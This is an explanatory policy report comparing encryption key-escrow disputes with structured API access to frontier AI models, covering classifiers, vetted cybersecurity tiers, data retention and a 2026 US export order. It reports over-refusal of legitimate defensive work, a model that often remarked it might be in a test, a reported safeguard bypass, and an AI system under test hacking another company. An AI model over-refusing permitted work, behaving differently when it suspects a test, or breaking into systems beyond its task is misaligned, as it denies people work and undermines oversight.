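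In December 2024 CISA advised people at high risk, such as senior officials, to communicate only through end-to-end encrypted services. The FBI had spent a decade asking companies to limit that kind of encryption. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the 1994 law also required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception, but it withdrew the ruling in November under new leadership.

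We cannot tell from two known cases how often intruders abuse such systems. Carriers in many countries have run wiretap equipment for decades, and most of it has never been involved in a public scandal. But the Greek tap was discovered only because the intruders made a mistake, so the number of known cases is a minimum.

### The argument since 2014

In September 2014 Apple began selling phones that it could not unlock for the police, and Google announced similar plans for Android. James Comey, then director of the FBI, called on companies to find a way to comply with court orders, but he did not propose a particular design.

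*Keys Under Doormats* answered him in July 2015. All eleven people who wrote the 1997 report worked on it, along with Susan Landau and three others. The paper argued that exceptional access would do more damage than in the 1990s, because so much more now depended on computer networks. It repeated the 1997 report's points about complexity, forward secrecy and stores of keys that attract thieves. It added that modern systems often use one key both to encrypt a message and to prove that nobody has changed it, so an agency with the key to read a message could also forge one. It also asked which governments would have access, since a company that opens phones for American courts will receive the same demand from China and will find it hard to explain a refusal.

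Police have a better case for access than critics sometimes allow. Officers ask for access only after a judge has approved the search, and the law has allowed such searches of homes and papers for centuries. Police can often still obtain records of who contacted whom, but these may not reveal what a kidnapper or child abuser is planning. Hacking into phones one at a time is expensive, which favours large agencies over local forces. It also gives police a reason to keep quiet about flaws that criminals can use. Companies already guard dangerous keys. Apple, for example, signs its software updates with secret keys that a thief could use to attack every iPhone.

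In 2018 Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, proposed a design that built on this last point. Each phone would store its own passcode, encrypted under the manufacturer's public key. Police who had seized the phone and obtained a warrant would send the encrypted passcode to the manufacturer, which would decrypt it and return it. The phone would then permanently block any changes to its contents. Police would need the phone in hand, so nobody could use the design for remote mass surveillance, and the owner would know that the phone had been taken.

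Critics replied that a company uses its update-signing keys rarely and under close control, but might need an unlocking key thousands of times a year, for police forces it could not easily check. This disagreement is narrower than the one about Clipper and partly factual, since it depends on how well a company can protect a key that its staff use every day.

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, the body to which the National Research Council belonged, returned to the subject in *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018). Its committee heard about possible designs from Ozzie, the computer scientist Stefan Savage and Ernest Brickell, who had led the review of Skipjack in 1993. Unlike its predecessor in 1996, the committee did not recommend a policy. It offered eight questions to ask of any proposal, covering:

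- how well it would give police the access they want
- its effect on the security of the data and of computer systems generally
- its effect on privacy and civil liberties
- its effect on trade and innovation
- its cost, and who would pay
- whether it fits existing law and other government priorities
- how it would work internationally
- how outsiders would evaluate and oversee it

Clipper would have done poorly on most of these. Ozzie's design does better on cost and on the risk of mass surveillance, but the international question is as hard for him as it was for NIST. A framework like this helps people compare proposals, but it cannot determine how much security they should give up for how much access.

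Also in 2018, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two officials of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, suggested that a messaging service could silently add the police to a conversation without weakening its encryption. The service would have to deceive its users about who was in the conversation. If people could no longer trust their app to list the participants correctly, they would have little reason to trust its encryption.

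### Plans in the European Union

The European Commission has so far produced plans and studies. In June 2025 it published a roadmap on police access to data, which promised a separate technology roadmap on encryption in 2026 and better decryption tools for Europol, the EU's police agency, from 2030. The roadmap did not require any company to build access into its products. A regulation adopted in 2023, which applies from 18 August 2026, lets authorities in one member state order a service provider in another to hand over electronic evidence, within eight hours in an emergency. Providers must supply encrypted data if they have it but do not have to decrypt it.

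A dispute over a 2022 European Commission proposal has drawn more public attention. Under the proposal, authorities could order messaging services to search for child sexual abuse material. A service with end-to-end encryption would probably have had to search messages on the user's own phone before encrypting them. Enough member states objected to compulsory searching that when their governments agreed a common position in November 2025, they supported voluntary searching instead.

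### Britain's orders to Apple

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to carry out warrants. Police still need a separate warrant to read anyone's data.

In early 2025 newspapers reported that Apple had received a notice requiring it to keep access to users' data in decrypted form. The main obstacle was Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts most of a customer's iCloud data with keys Apple does not have. In February Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain. It also challenged the government at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance.

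The government asked the tribunal to keep even the existence of the case secret. The tribunal refused in April 2025, and Judges Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) recount what followed. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" that would have exposed Americans' data. In October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty are pursuing a separate claim.

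On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled that the government could no longer refuse to confirm that it had given Apple a notice. The judges held that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). A government spokesperson responded that Apple had lawfully helped the police and intelligence agencies catch criminals for several years (The News International, *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*).

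The British approach avoids the weakness that defeated Clipper, because it does not depend on customers choosing a product with police access. But a company can respond as Apple did, by withdrawing its strongest protection from the country instead of building a way around it. Ordinary customers' data there then becomes easier for police to obtain with a warrant, and easier for a thief to steal by breaking into the company's systems.

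The notice is also far more secret than Clipper, whose draft standard was open to public comment. British users know that a notice exists but not what it requires Apple to do. The tribunal has not yet decided whether to publish any of the notice's contents, and the parties expect it to hear the main case in the first half of 2027.

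## How API-only and structured access to AI models work

Britain's dispute with Apple arose because Apple had built a service whose contents it could not read. A company that hosts an AI model can usually read what its customers send, because its computers have to process every request in readable form before the model can answer. The company can therefore check what people ask for, keep a record of it and stop serving them. Customers never receive the model's weights.

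Structured access is API-only access with added rules about who may do what with the model. The largest providers now let anyone with an account use restricted versions of their best models, while vetted users can apply to a trusted-access programme with fewer restrictions.

### The proposal of 2022

Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, named the approach in *Structured Access* (2022). He argued that AI software is a tool people can use without possessing it, as well as information a developer can share or withhold. A developer could therefore offer a model's safe abilities while keeping the dangerous ones from spreading.

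The developer then has to restrict what people do with the system and stop them from removing the restrictions by altering the software or taking it apart. Clipper's designers tried to prevent tampering by making the chip hard to open. Shevlane preferred cloud services to software on the user's own machine because a developer has more control over a system that stays on its own servers.

He thought both the cloud services and the institutions around them could be improved. The services have since developed a great deal, and a provider can now relax its safeguards for one employee or even one request. The institutions have developed less, and each company still largely writes its own rules on who qualifies, though the US government now takes part in some decisions.

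### What happens to one request

Suppose a security engineer at a hospital finds a flaw in its appointment software. To show her managers how serious the flaw is, she wants an exploit, a program that uses it to break in. She asks Claude Fable 5.2, a model that the American company Anthropic released in November 2026, to write one.

Her request arrives with an API key, a secret string that identifies the hospital's account. Someone at the hospital opened that account by accepting the terms of use and setting up billing. For ordinary use, the company often checks little else about identity, so it knows who is paying but may know almost nothing about the person typing.

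Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, then check the request for signs of misuse. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers. The company passed flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, and told the user. With Fable 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), flagged cybersecurity requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5. The classifiers block requests to write exploits, so the engineer would get her answer from Opus 4.8.

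Developers also train the model itself to refuse certain requests, so it may refuse even when no classifier steps in. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of requests for advanced hacking work, such as getting round a login. The company's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of the requests with the surrounding filters on and 2.0% with them off. Removing the filters made almost no difference because training alone led the model to refuse nearly everything. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. OpenAI wrote the test and chose unusually risky requests, so the figures do not show how often the general model turns away a typical defender.

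A provider can also run a classifier on the answer as the model writes it, and stop the answer partway if the classifier flags it. This catches cases where a harmless-looking question leads to a dangerous answer.

The provider then stores the exchange, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and staff may read what they flag. For GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November 2026, the company added more frequent check-ins during high-risk work, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. If reviewers find misuse, the company can restrict or close the account, and the customer has no copy of the model to keep using. People sometimes get past these safeguards. Anthropic thinks preventing this completely is probably impossible, so it tries to make attempts slow and difficult enough that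 it can catch them.

### What the provider can read

The engineer gets only text back, while the company receives everything she sends, including any code or patient records she pastes in. Encryption protects the request on its way to the servers, but the servers have to decrypt it before the model can use it.

How long the company can read a customer's requests and answers depends on its retention rules. Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep them. In June 2026 Anthropic ended this for Fable 5 and more powerful models, requiring that all traffic be kept for 30 days, even when customers reached the models through another company's cloud. It said it needed the data to detect new kinds of attack and to reduce mistaken blocks. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it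 after 30 days in almost all cases.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reported that customers pushed back. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted that the 30-day window matched one in a White House order on sharing new models with the government, and suggested that safety monitoring and government visibility were now close together. The matching windows are weak evidence of a link, because the order concerned companies' models rather than their customers' messages.

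Anthropic responded in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The company's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that customers will store the records in cloud storage they control. Automated monitoring will still check the records, but by default the customer will do any human review. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn. It was not yet generally available in early December, and Anthropic was meanwhile exempting eligible customers from the retention it had made compulsory in June.

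Even if the records are stored elsewhere, the request is still in readable form on the provider's servers while the model is working. With confidential computing, which some processors support, a program can run in a sealed area of memory that the machine's operator cannot read. The processor also signs a statement identifying the program, and the customer's software can check that statement before sending anything. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, uses a related design to process some iPhone requests on servers, where Apple's own staff are not supposed to be able to read them.

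A provider could screen requests on such a machine by running the classifiers inside the sealed area, but someone would have to decide in advance what the program may send out. If it sends only a warning that an account looks suspicious, staff cannot read the exchange to check whether the warning was a mistake. Sending the text would let them check, but the customer would lose the privacy that the sealed area was meant to provide. Customers would also have to trust the maker of the processor.

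### One model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic sells each version of its most powerful model under two names, and the hospital's engineer could ask for the one with looser safeguards. As Anthropic explained in September, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable is open to everyone and Mythos only to vetted users. Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in software but not write exploits for them. It hands requests for penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system, to a weaker model. Anthropic kept the two names when it released version 5.2 on 9 November.

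Security workers apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which the company expanded in October from one level of access to three. Biologists have a separate programme, and approval in one field does not loosen the safeguards in the other.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Break-in tests of critical systems such as power grids |
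| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present | None |

An individual must show a government photo ID and describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number, and attest that it uses multi-factor login and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will also need a login method that resists phishing.

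Red Team Access requires much more. A testing firm needs a recognised credential, such as an industry accreditation or public credit for a recently discovered flaw. A small firm without one can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, has two testers with offensive security certificates, and has done recent work for a client. Applicants must also attest that they run background checks on staff. Anthropic's software can enforce some conditions, such as how soon an API key expires, but the company relies partly on what applicants tell it for others. Anthropic reviews every organisation for Specialized Access together with the US government.

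With Defense Access, the engineer could confirm that the flaw was real. To write exploits, the hospital would need Red Team Access, which would require its own testing team with evidence of its skills. If it hired a testing firm instead, the firm would have to apply and get a second approval before using the model for clients. The hospital would receive finished work reviewed by the firm's staff, but could not query the model directly.

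Help Net Security reports that companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.2 through a product called Claude Security, even if they have not joined the programme. The product scans their code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review, but they cannot ask the model for anything else through it. This is probably the closest current example of Shevlane's idea of AI as a tool that people use at arm's length.

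### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI offers vetted security workers two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced testing. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that the company was delaying its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, after safety tests showed that it had critical hacking abilities. OpenAI now offers Astra, but with its standard safeguards for the public and most Blue users. The table shows OpenAI's account of access at the end of November.

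| Model | Public | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals only if the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
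| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

The Blue tier has become less useful as the models have improved. In August it removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest general model in the programme, but it has no effect on GPT-6.2. A defender who wants the newest general model with fewer refusals now needs Red.

Red has also become harder to get into. In August OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals and organisations, but by late November individuals could apply only for Blue, though a few had access to Red as an exception. OpenAI checks applicants' identity and intended use, and considers how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Since September it has also required individuals to use hardware security keys, small devices that prove who is logging in. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval, and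 approved users have to turn on the looser safeguards themselves.

Anthropic and OpenAI also loosen their safeguards in different ways. Mythos is Anthropic's public model with fewer restrictions around it, so the company can widen a customer's access by changing settings. OpenAI's most permissive option, GPT-5.6-Cyber, is a separate model with further training that changed how it responds.

### How many people have access

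In June 2026 about 200 organisations had access to Mythos, including 150 that Anthropic had just added, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). More than 100 companies and institutions regained access to Mythos 5 later that summer after an interruption, according to DW. Mythos 5.1, released in September, was available only to a set of US organisations.

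Defense Access now includes Mythos models, so an independent researcher with an ordinary paid subscription can apply for a model that only selected organisations could use in June. Anthropic has not published a total since then. OpenAI says Daybreak includes "thousands" of security professionals, according to The Vanguard USA, but does not separate Blue from Red. Even several thousand would be a small share of the world's security workers and a tiny share of the people who use the public models.

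### Blocked requests

Anthropic said Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch. Because attackers are rare, nearly everyone affected could still be innocent. If one session in 10,000 came from an attacker, and the classifiers intervened in 5% of sessions, including that one, 499 of the 500 affected sessions would be harmless.

The classifiers also affect some users much more than others, which the average doesn't show. A novelist might never notice them, but Fable 5 sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model, so a biologist could hardly use Fable 5 for research. Anthropic said it had made the safeguards broader than it wanted to release the model sooner.

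The safeguards have become less intrusive since then. By September, the filters intervened 85% less often on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. Cybersecurity interventions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had fallen by about 60% per session, partly because Anthropic had begun to let Fable look for software flaws. In November, Help Net Security reported another fall of about 60% in cybersecurity blocks between Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Together, the two falls would mean about 84% fewer cybersecurity blocks than in June, although the second figure covered more products. All these figures come from Anthropic, and none gives the share of the remaining blocks that are mistakes.

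Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, comparing their test scores gives a rough measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, according to Anthropic. On a related set of scientific computing tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2, a difference too small to mean much. The safeguards would affect a security team far more, because the classifiers block the tasks it cares about.

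Axios reported in August that many cyber defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading AI models, and OpenAI acknowledged that its filters can block legitimate defensive work. According to The Vanguard USA, some researchers complained to TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. They have a point, because a filter restricts only people who use the filtered model. Vetting users helps, but Anthropic warns that its filters may still block approved users from doing work that their tier allows.

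### Prices and withdrawal

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. Fable 5 launched at twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It cost $10 per million tokens the customer sent and $50 per million the model wrote, so a job that sent a million tokens and received 100,000 cost $15. The same job costs $12 at Fable 5.2's prices of $8 and $40. Anthropic argued that a better model could still be cheaper per finished task, which is plausible for long jobs that a weaker model would get wrong. Mythos costs the same as Fable, so vetted users do not pay extra for looser safeguards.

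The price still matters for defenders who want to check large amounts of code. The Vanguard USA relays a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, cost $1.2 million and covered 948 potential flaws, or about $1,270 each. Few volunteer projects could pay for such a search. OpenAI is offering defenders $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak*, while Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million for work on open-source software. The credits help, but the provider decides who receives them.

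With an open-weight model, customers can compare prices across hosts, run it on their own machines, and keep using it if the developer changes its plans. Fable 5's customers had none of these options when Anthropic suspended it and Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026, after a directive from the US government. A hospital or bank that had built a service around Fable 5 would have had to switch to another model at short notice. Anthropic apologised for the disruption and later restored both models.

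Customers can also lose access for smaller reasons. If an organisation with Red Team Access exceeds its limit of 75 users on Anthropic's developer platform, all its approved workspaces lose the looser safeguards until it is back within the limit. Anthropic can also restrict or withdraw vetted access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but the programme's rules mention no appeal to anyone outside the company.

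### Outside research and modification

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its internal calculations as it runs, retrain it to see how its behaviour changes, and keep a fixed copy so that others can repeat their experiments. With an ordinary API account, they can send requests and study the answers. Some providers have let customers retrain certain models through the API, but the provider keeps the resulting weights and decides which changes to allow.

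*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) proposed giving academics structured access to companies' models, so that more people, including social scientists and ethicists, could study them independently. It called for a standard procedure across companies, perhaps through the National AI Research Resource, an American programme that shares computing power with researchers. It also noted that access could be unfair, since well-connected universities might get most of the places.

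Other proposals would go further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to examine a model's inner workings and learn how its developer trained it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks companies to promise not to suspend or sue people who test their models in good faith. Without that promise, researchers who test safeguards risk suspension or a lawsuit because they can look like people trying to misuse the model.

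The companies have granted part of this, mostly to outside testers they choose themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, METR (a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do) and a group called Frontier Design all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. Such testers can find serious problems early. Anthropic also gives scientists free credits and offers vetted users looser safeguards, which let researchers do more with the model but not see inside it. The companies have reason to be cautious, because every outsider with access to the weights adds to the risk of theft.

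The tests of Fable 5.2 show why deeper access matters. The model wrote more often than any other recent Claude model that it might be in a test, Help Net Security reports, and Anthropic said this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company could also draw on monitoring during training, its staff's exchanges with the model and studies of the model's inner workings. A university researcher with an API account has only the model's answers, and cannot easily tell whether it would behave the same way outside a test.

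Measures against copying can also hinder research. In September, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's reasoning, and said it would extend the rule to all users with later models. It expected the change to affect few customers' systems. But it may make some honest experiments harder, because changing one part of a conversation and comparing the results is a natural way to study how a model reasons.

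Researchers also depend on the provider to keep old models running. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, after which outsiders can't repeat experiments on it through the API.

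## How governments act through companies that host models

Clipper would have let the government decrypt a call without any help from the phone's maker. Officials have no such access to a hosted AI model, because the weights, the filters and the customers' messages are all on the provider's computers. They have to work through the provider, by ordering it to cut off customers, demanding its records or asking it for promises.

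In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off customers. Within hours, nobody outside the company could use its two newest models.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the same model with looser safeguards, to a small group of vetted partners. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

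Reporters later saw a copy of the letter, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence to export the models anywhere or to transfer them to a foreign national in the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use them, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

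The order left Americans free to use both models, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Its older models kept running.

The government acted after Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. But Anthropic said the method had turned up a few minor software flaws, and that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit the flaw.

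In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that all eight of the other models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others with the report could repeat the test. The government published no evidence for its account. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release beforehand. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

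### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Such letters take effect without public consultation.

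Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities provide some factual basis for concern about that risk, but knows of no precedent for applying the rule to all foreigners worldwide.

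The harder question is whether a customer abroad who sends a request and gets text back has received an export at all. The export licences of the 1990s covered encryption software that left the country, whereas Fable 5 stayed on the provider's servers. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who called the government's authority "facially plausible" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), distinguishes three things that officials might be controlling:

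- **The weights.** These fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so a control would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including researchers who might be needed to fix the safeguards.
- **Dangerous answers.** Instructions for a cyberattack might count as technology under the rules. This would justify controlling particular answers, and a ban on all foreign use only if the filters could not hold those answers back.
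- **Any use of the model.** The order covered this, and it is the hardest to fit into the existing rules.

Three advisory opinions from the department, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power to control it.

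The essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* in the Harvard Law Review considers the government's best reply, that access to a hosted model might eventually amount to handing over the technology. A foreign company could send the model enormous numbers of questions and use the answers to train a copy, a technique called distillation. The essay answers that people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The analogy is good, though distillation may be a more practical way to copy an AI model than reverse engineering is to copy ordinary software.

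The essay also suggests that Anthropic could rely on an exemption for software that is already widely available. That argument is in tension with the main one, because if customers never received the model, it is hard to say that Anthropic published it.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its legal powers. The 2018 Act exempts the department's decisions from the usual court review of government agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that officials went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. A week later the department lifted the controls, which removed most of the need for an injunction.

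Four members of the House, two from each party, had already written to Lutnick on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what it would have to do to get the order lifted. At a hearing in July, the department's export chief, Jeffrey Kessler, said other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, but pointed to a different part of the Commerce Department when asked who had made it.

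### How the order ended

The department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex to his letter, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that there were more than 100 of these organisations, all American. It also reported American concern that an earlier partner, said to be a South Korean telephone company, was too close to China. The letter did not mention Fable 5.

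On 30 June, after 18 days, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day. Mythos 5 initially returned only to the approved American organisations.

Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had promised in return to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for releasing these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed, as Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*.

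Anthropic separately made public commitments to give officials early access to models that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security, let them test the safeguards, and set aside computing power for their research. It also trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but stopped harmless programming requests more often.

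These promises had no published deadlines or penalties, but the possibility of another letter gave them force. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process in the president's executive order of 2 June. Under that process, developers can share a model with the government up to 30 days before release.

The effect had also already reached OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners approved by the government. It did so at the White House's request, without an order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but did not like "the government picking the customers", according to the Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

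### Other ways to act through a provider

Governments can also use other powers, which differ a great deal in how much protection they give the company.

| Route | Who decides | Standard | Notice | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export letter | Commerce Secretary | Risk of military intelligence use, or technology essential to national security | The letter itself | Limited court review |
| EU restriction on a model | European Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | Normally at least ten working days to respond | EU courts |
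| US warrant for a user's messages | Judge | Probable cause of a crime | To the provider, though a court can bar it from telling the user | The provider can object in court, and a defendant can challenge the evidence |
| White House accord of September 2026 | The companies | Their own controls, with outside audits | None needed | None needed |

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and require its provider to restrict it, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

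The Commission can first open a formal dialogue with the company and make any promises the company offers legally binding. Anthropic reached a similar agreement with the US government, but only after its models had gone offline. The European standard for restricting a model is still loose. The Act requires a serious and substantiated concern before the Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk, but it requires only that restricting a model be "necessary and appropriate". In urgent cases the Commission can give the company less time to reply.

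Of these routes, a demand for users' records is the closest to key escrow. Clipper gave police access to what people said while leaving their phones working, and a warrant for a customer's requests and answers also gives access to content. An order to suspend a model stops people using it but doesn't reveal what they wrote. In October 2025 Forbes reported what it described as the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data.

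The provider can examine the warrant and object to it, which a Clipper phone's maker could not have done. Police can get only the records that exist, which for Fable 5 in June generally meant those from the last 30 days. When a customer stores the records itself, officials may have to get them from the customer. Courts can also override a company's promise to delete records. In 2025 a judge hearing the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, and the order lasted several months.

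On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). The accord is not legally enforceable and gives officials no new power to block a model.

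Some members of Congress want such a power written into law. In July, after an OpenAI system under test hacked into another company, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, as reported in DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Lieu had also signed the June letter to Lutnick, which is compatible with the bill because the government could have the power to stop a model and still follow a published standard for doing it. Anthropic took a similar position in June, accepting that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law.

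### The argument about free speech

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids expression before it happens. American courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. They normally expect a system of licences for speech to have short deadlines and a quick route to a judge, but the June letter had neither.

Opponents of controls on AI models draw on the encryption cases of the 1990s. EFF backed Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program without an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him, two to one. The majority reasoned that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the ruling never became binding precedent.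 EFF now argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns, because people need such tools to express themselves.

Some precedents also favour the government. In 1996 a judge in the Washington federal court where Legion later sued upheld a licence requirement for exporting a disk of encryption code, although anyone could export the book that printed the same code. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did. By the same reasoning, an order against a model that can write working attacks targets the attacks. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

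The strength of the speech argument depends on what the government restricts. It is strongest for a research paper, which is plainly speech. An order against releasing a model's weights would block publication, as in Bernstein's case, but people don't read billions of numbers to learn an idea, so the panel's reasoning applies poorly to weights. An order against API access would stop a company from providing a service, and the company's customers would have to argue that they have a right to the model's answers or to a tool that helps them write.

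The June order could have been hard to defend even under the gentler test that courts use for rules about what a program does. Under that test, a rule must not restrict much more speech than it needs to. The order stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 for anything, including essays and translation, because of a hacking risk that Anthropic said other public models also posed.

Another complaint concerns the filters on Fable 5 when it came back. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. SpeechMap, a project that measures which requests AI models refuse, argues in its blog post *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* that officials had therefore helped decide what the model would help people write. Because the talks were private, users could not tell which limits Anthropic had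 chosen and which the government had.

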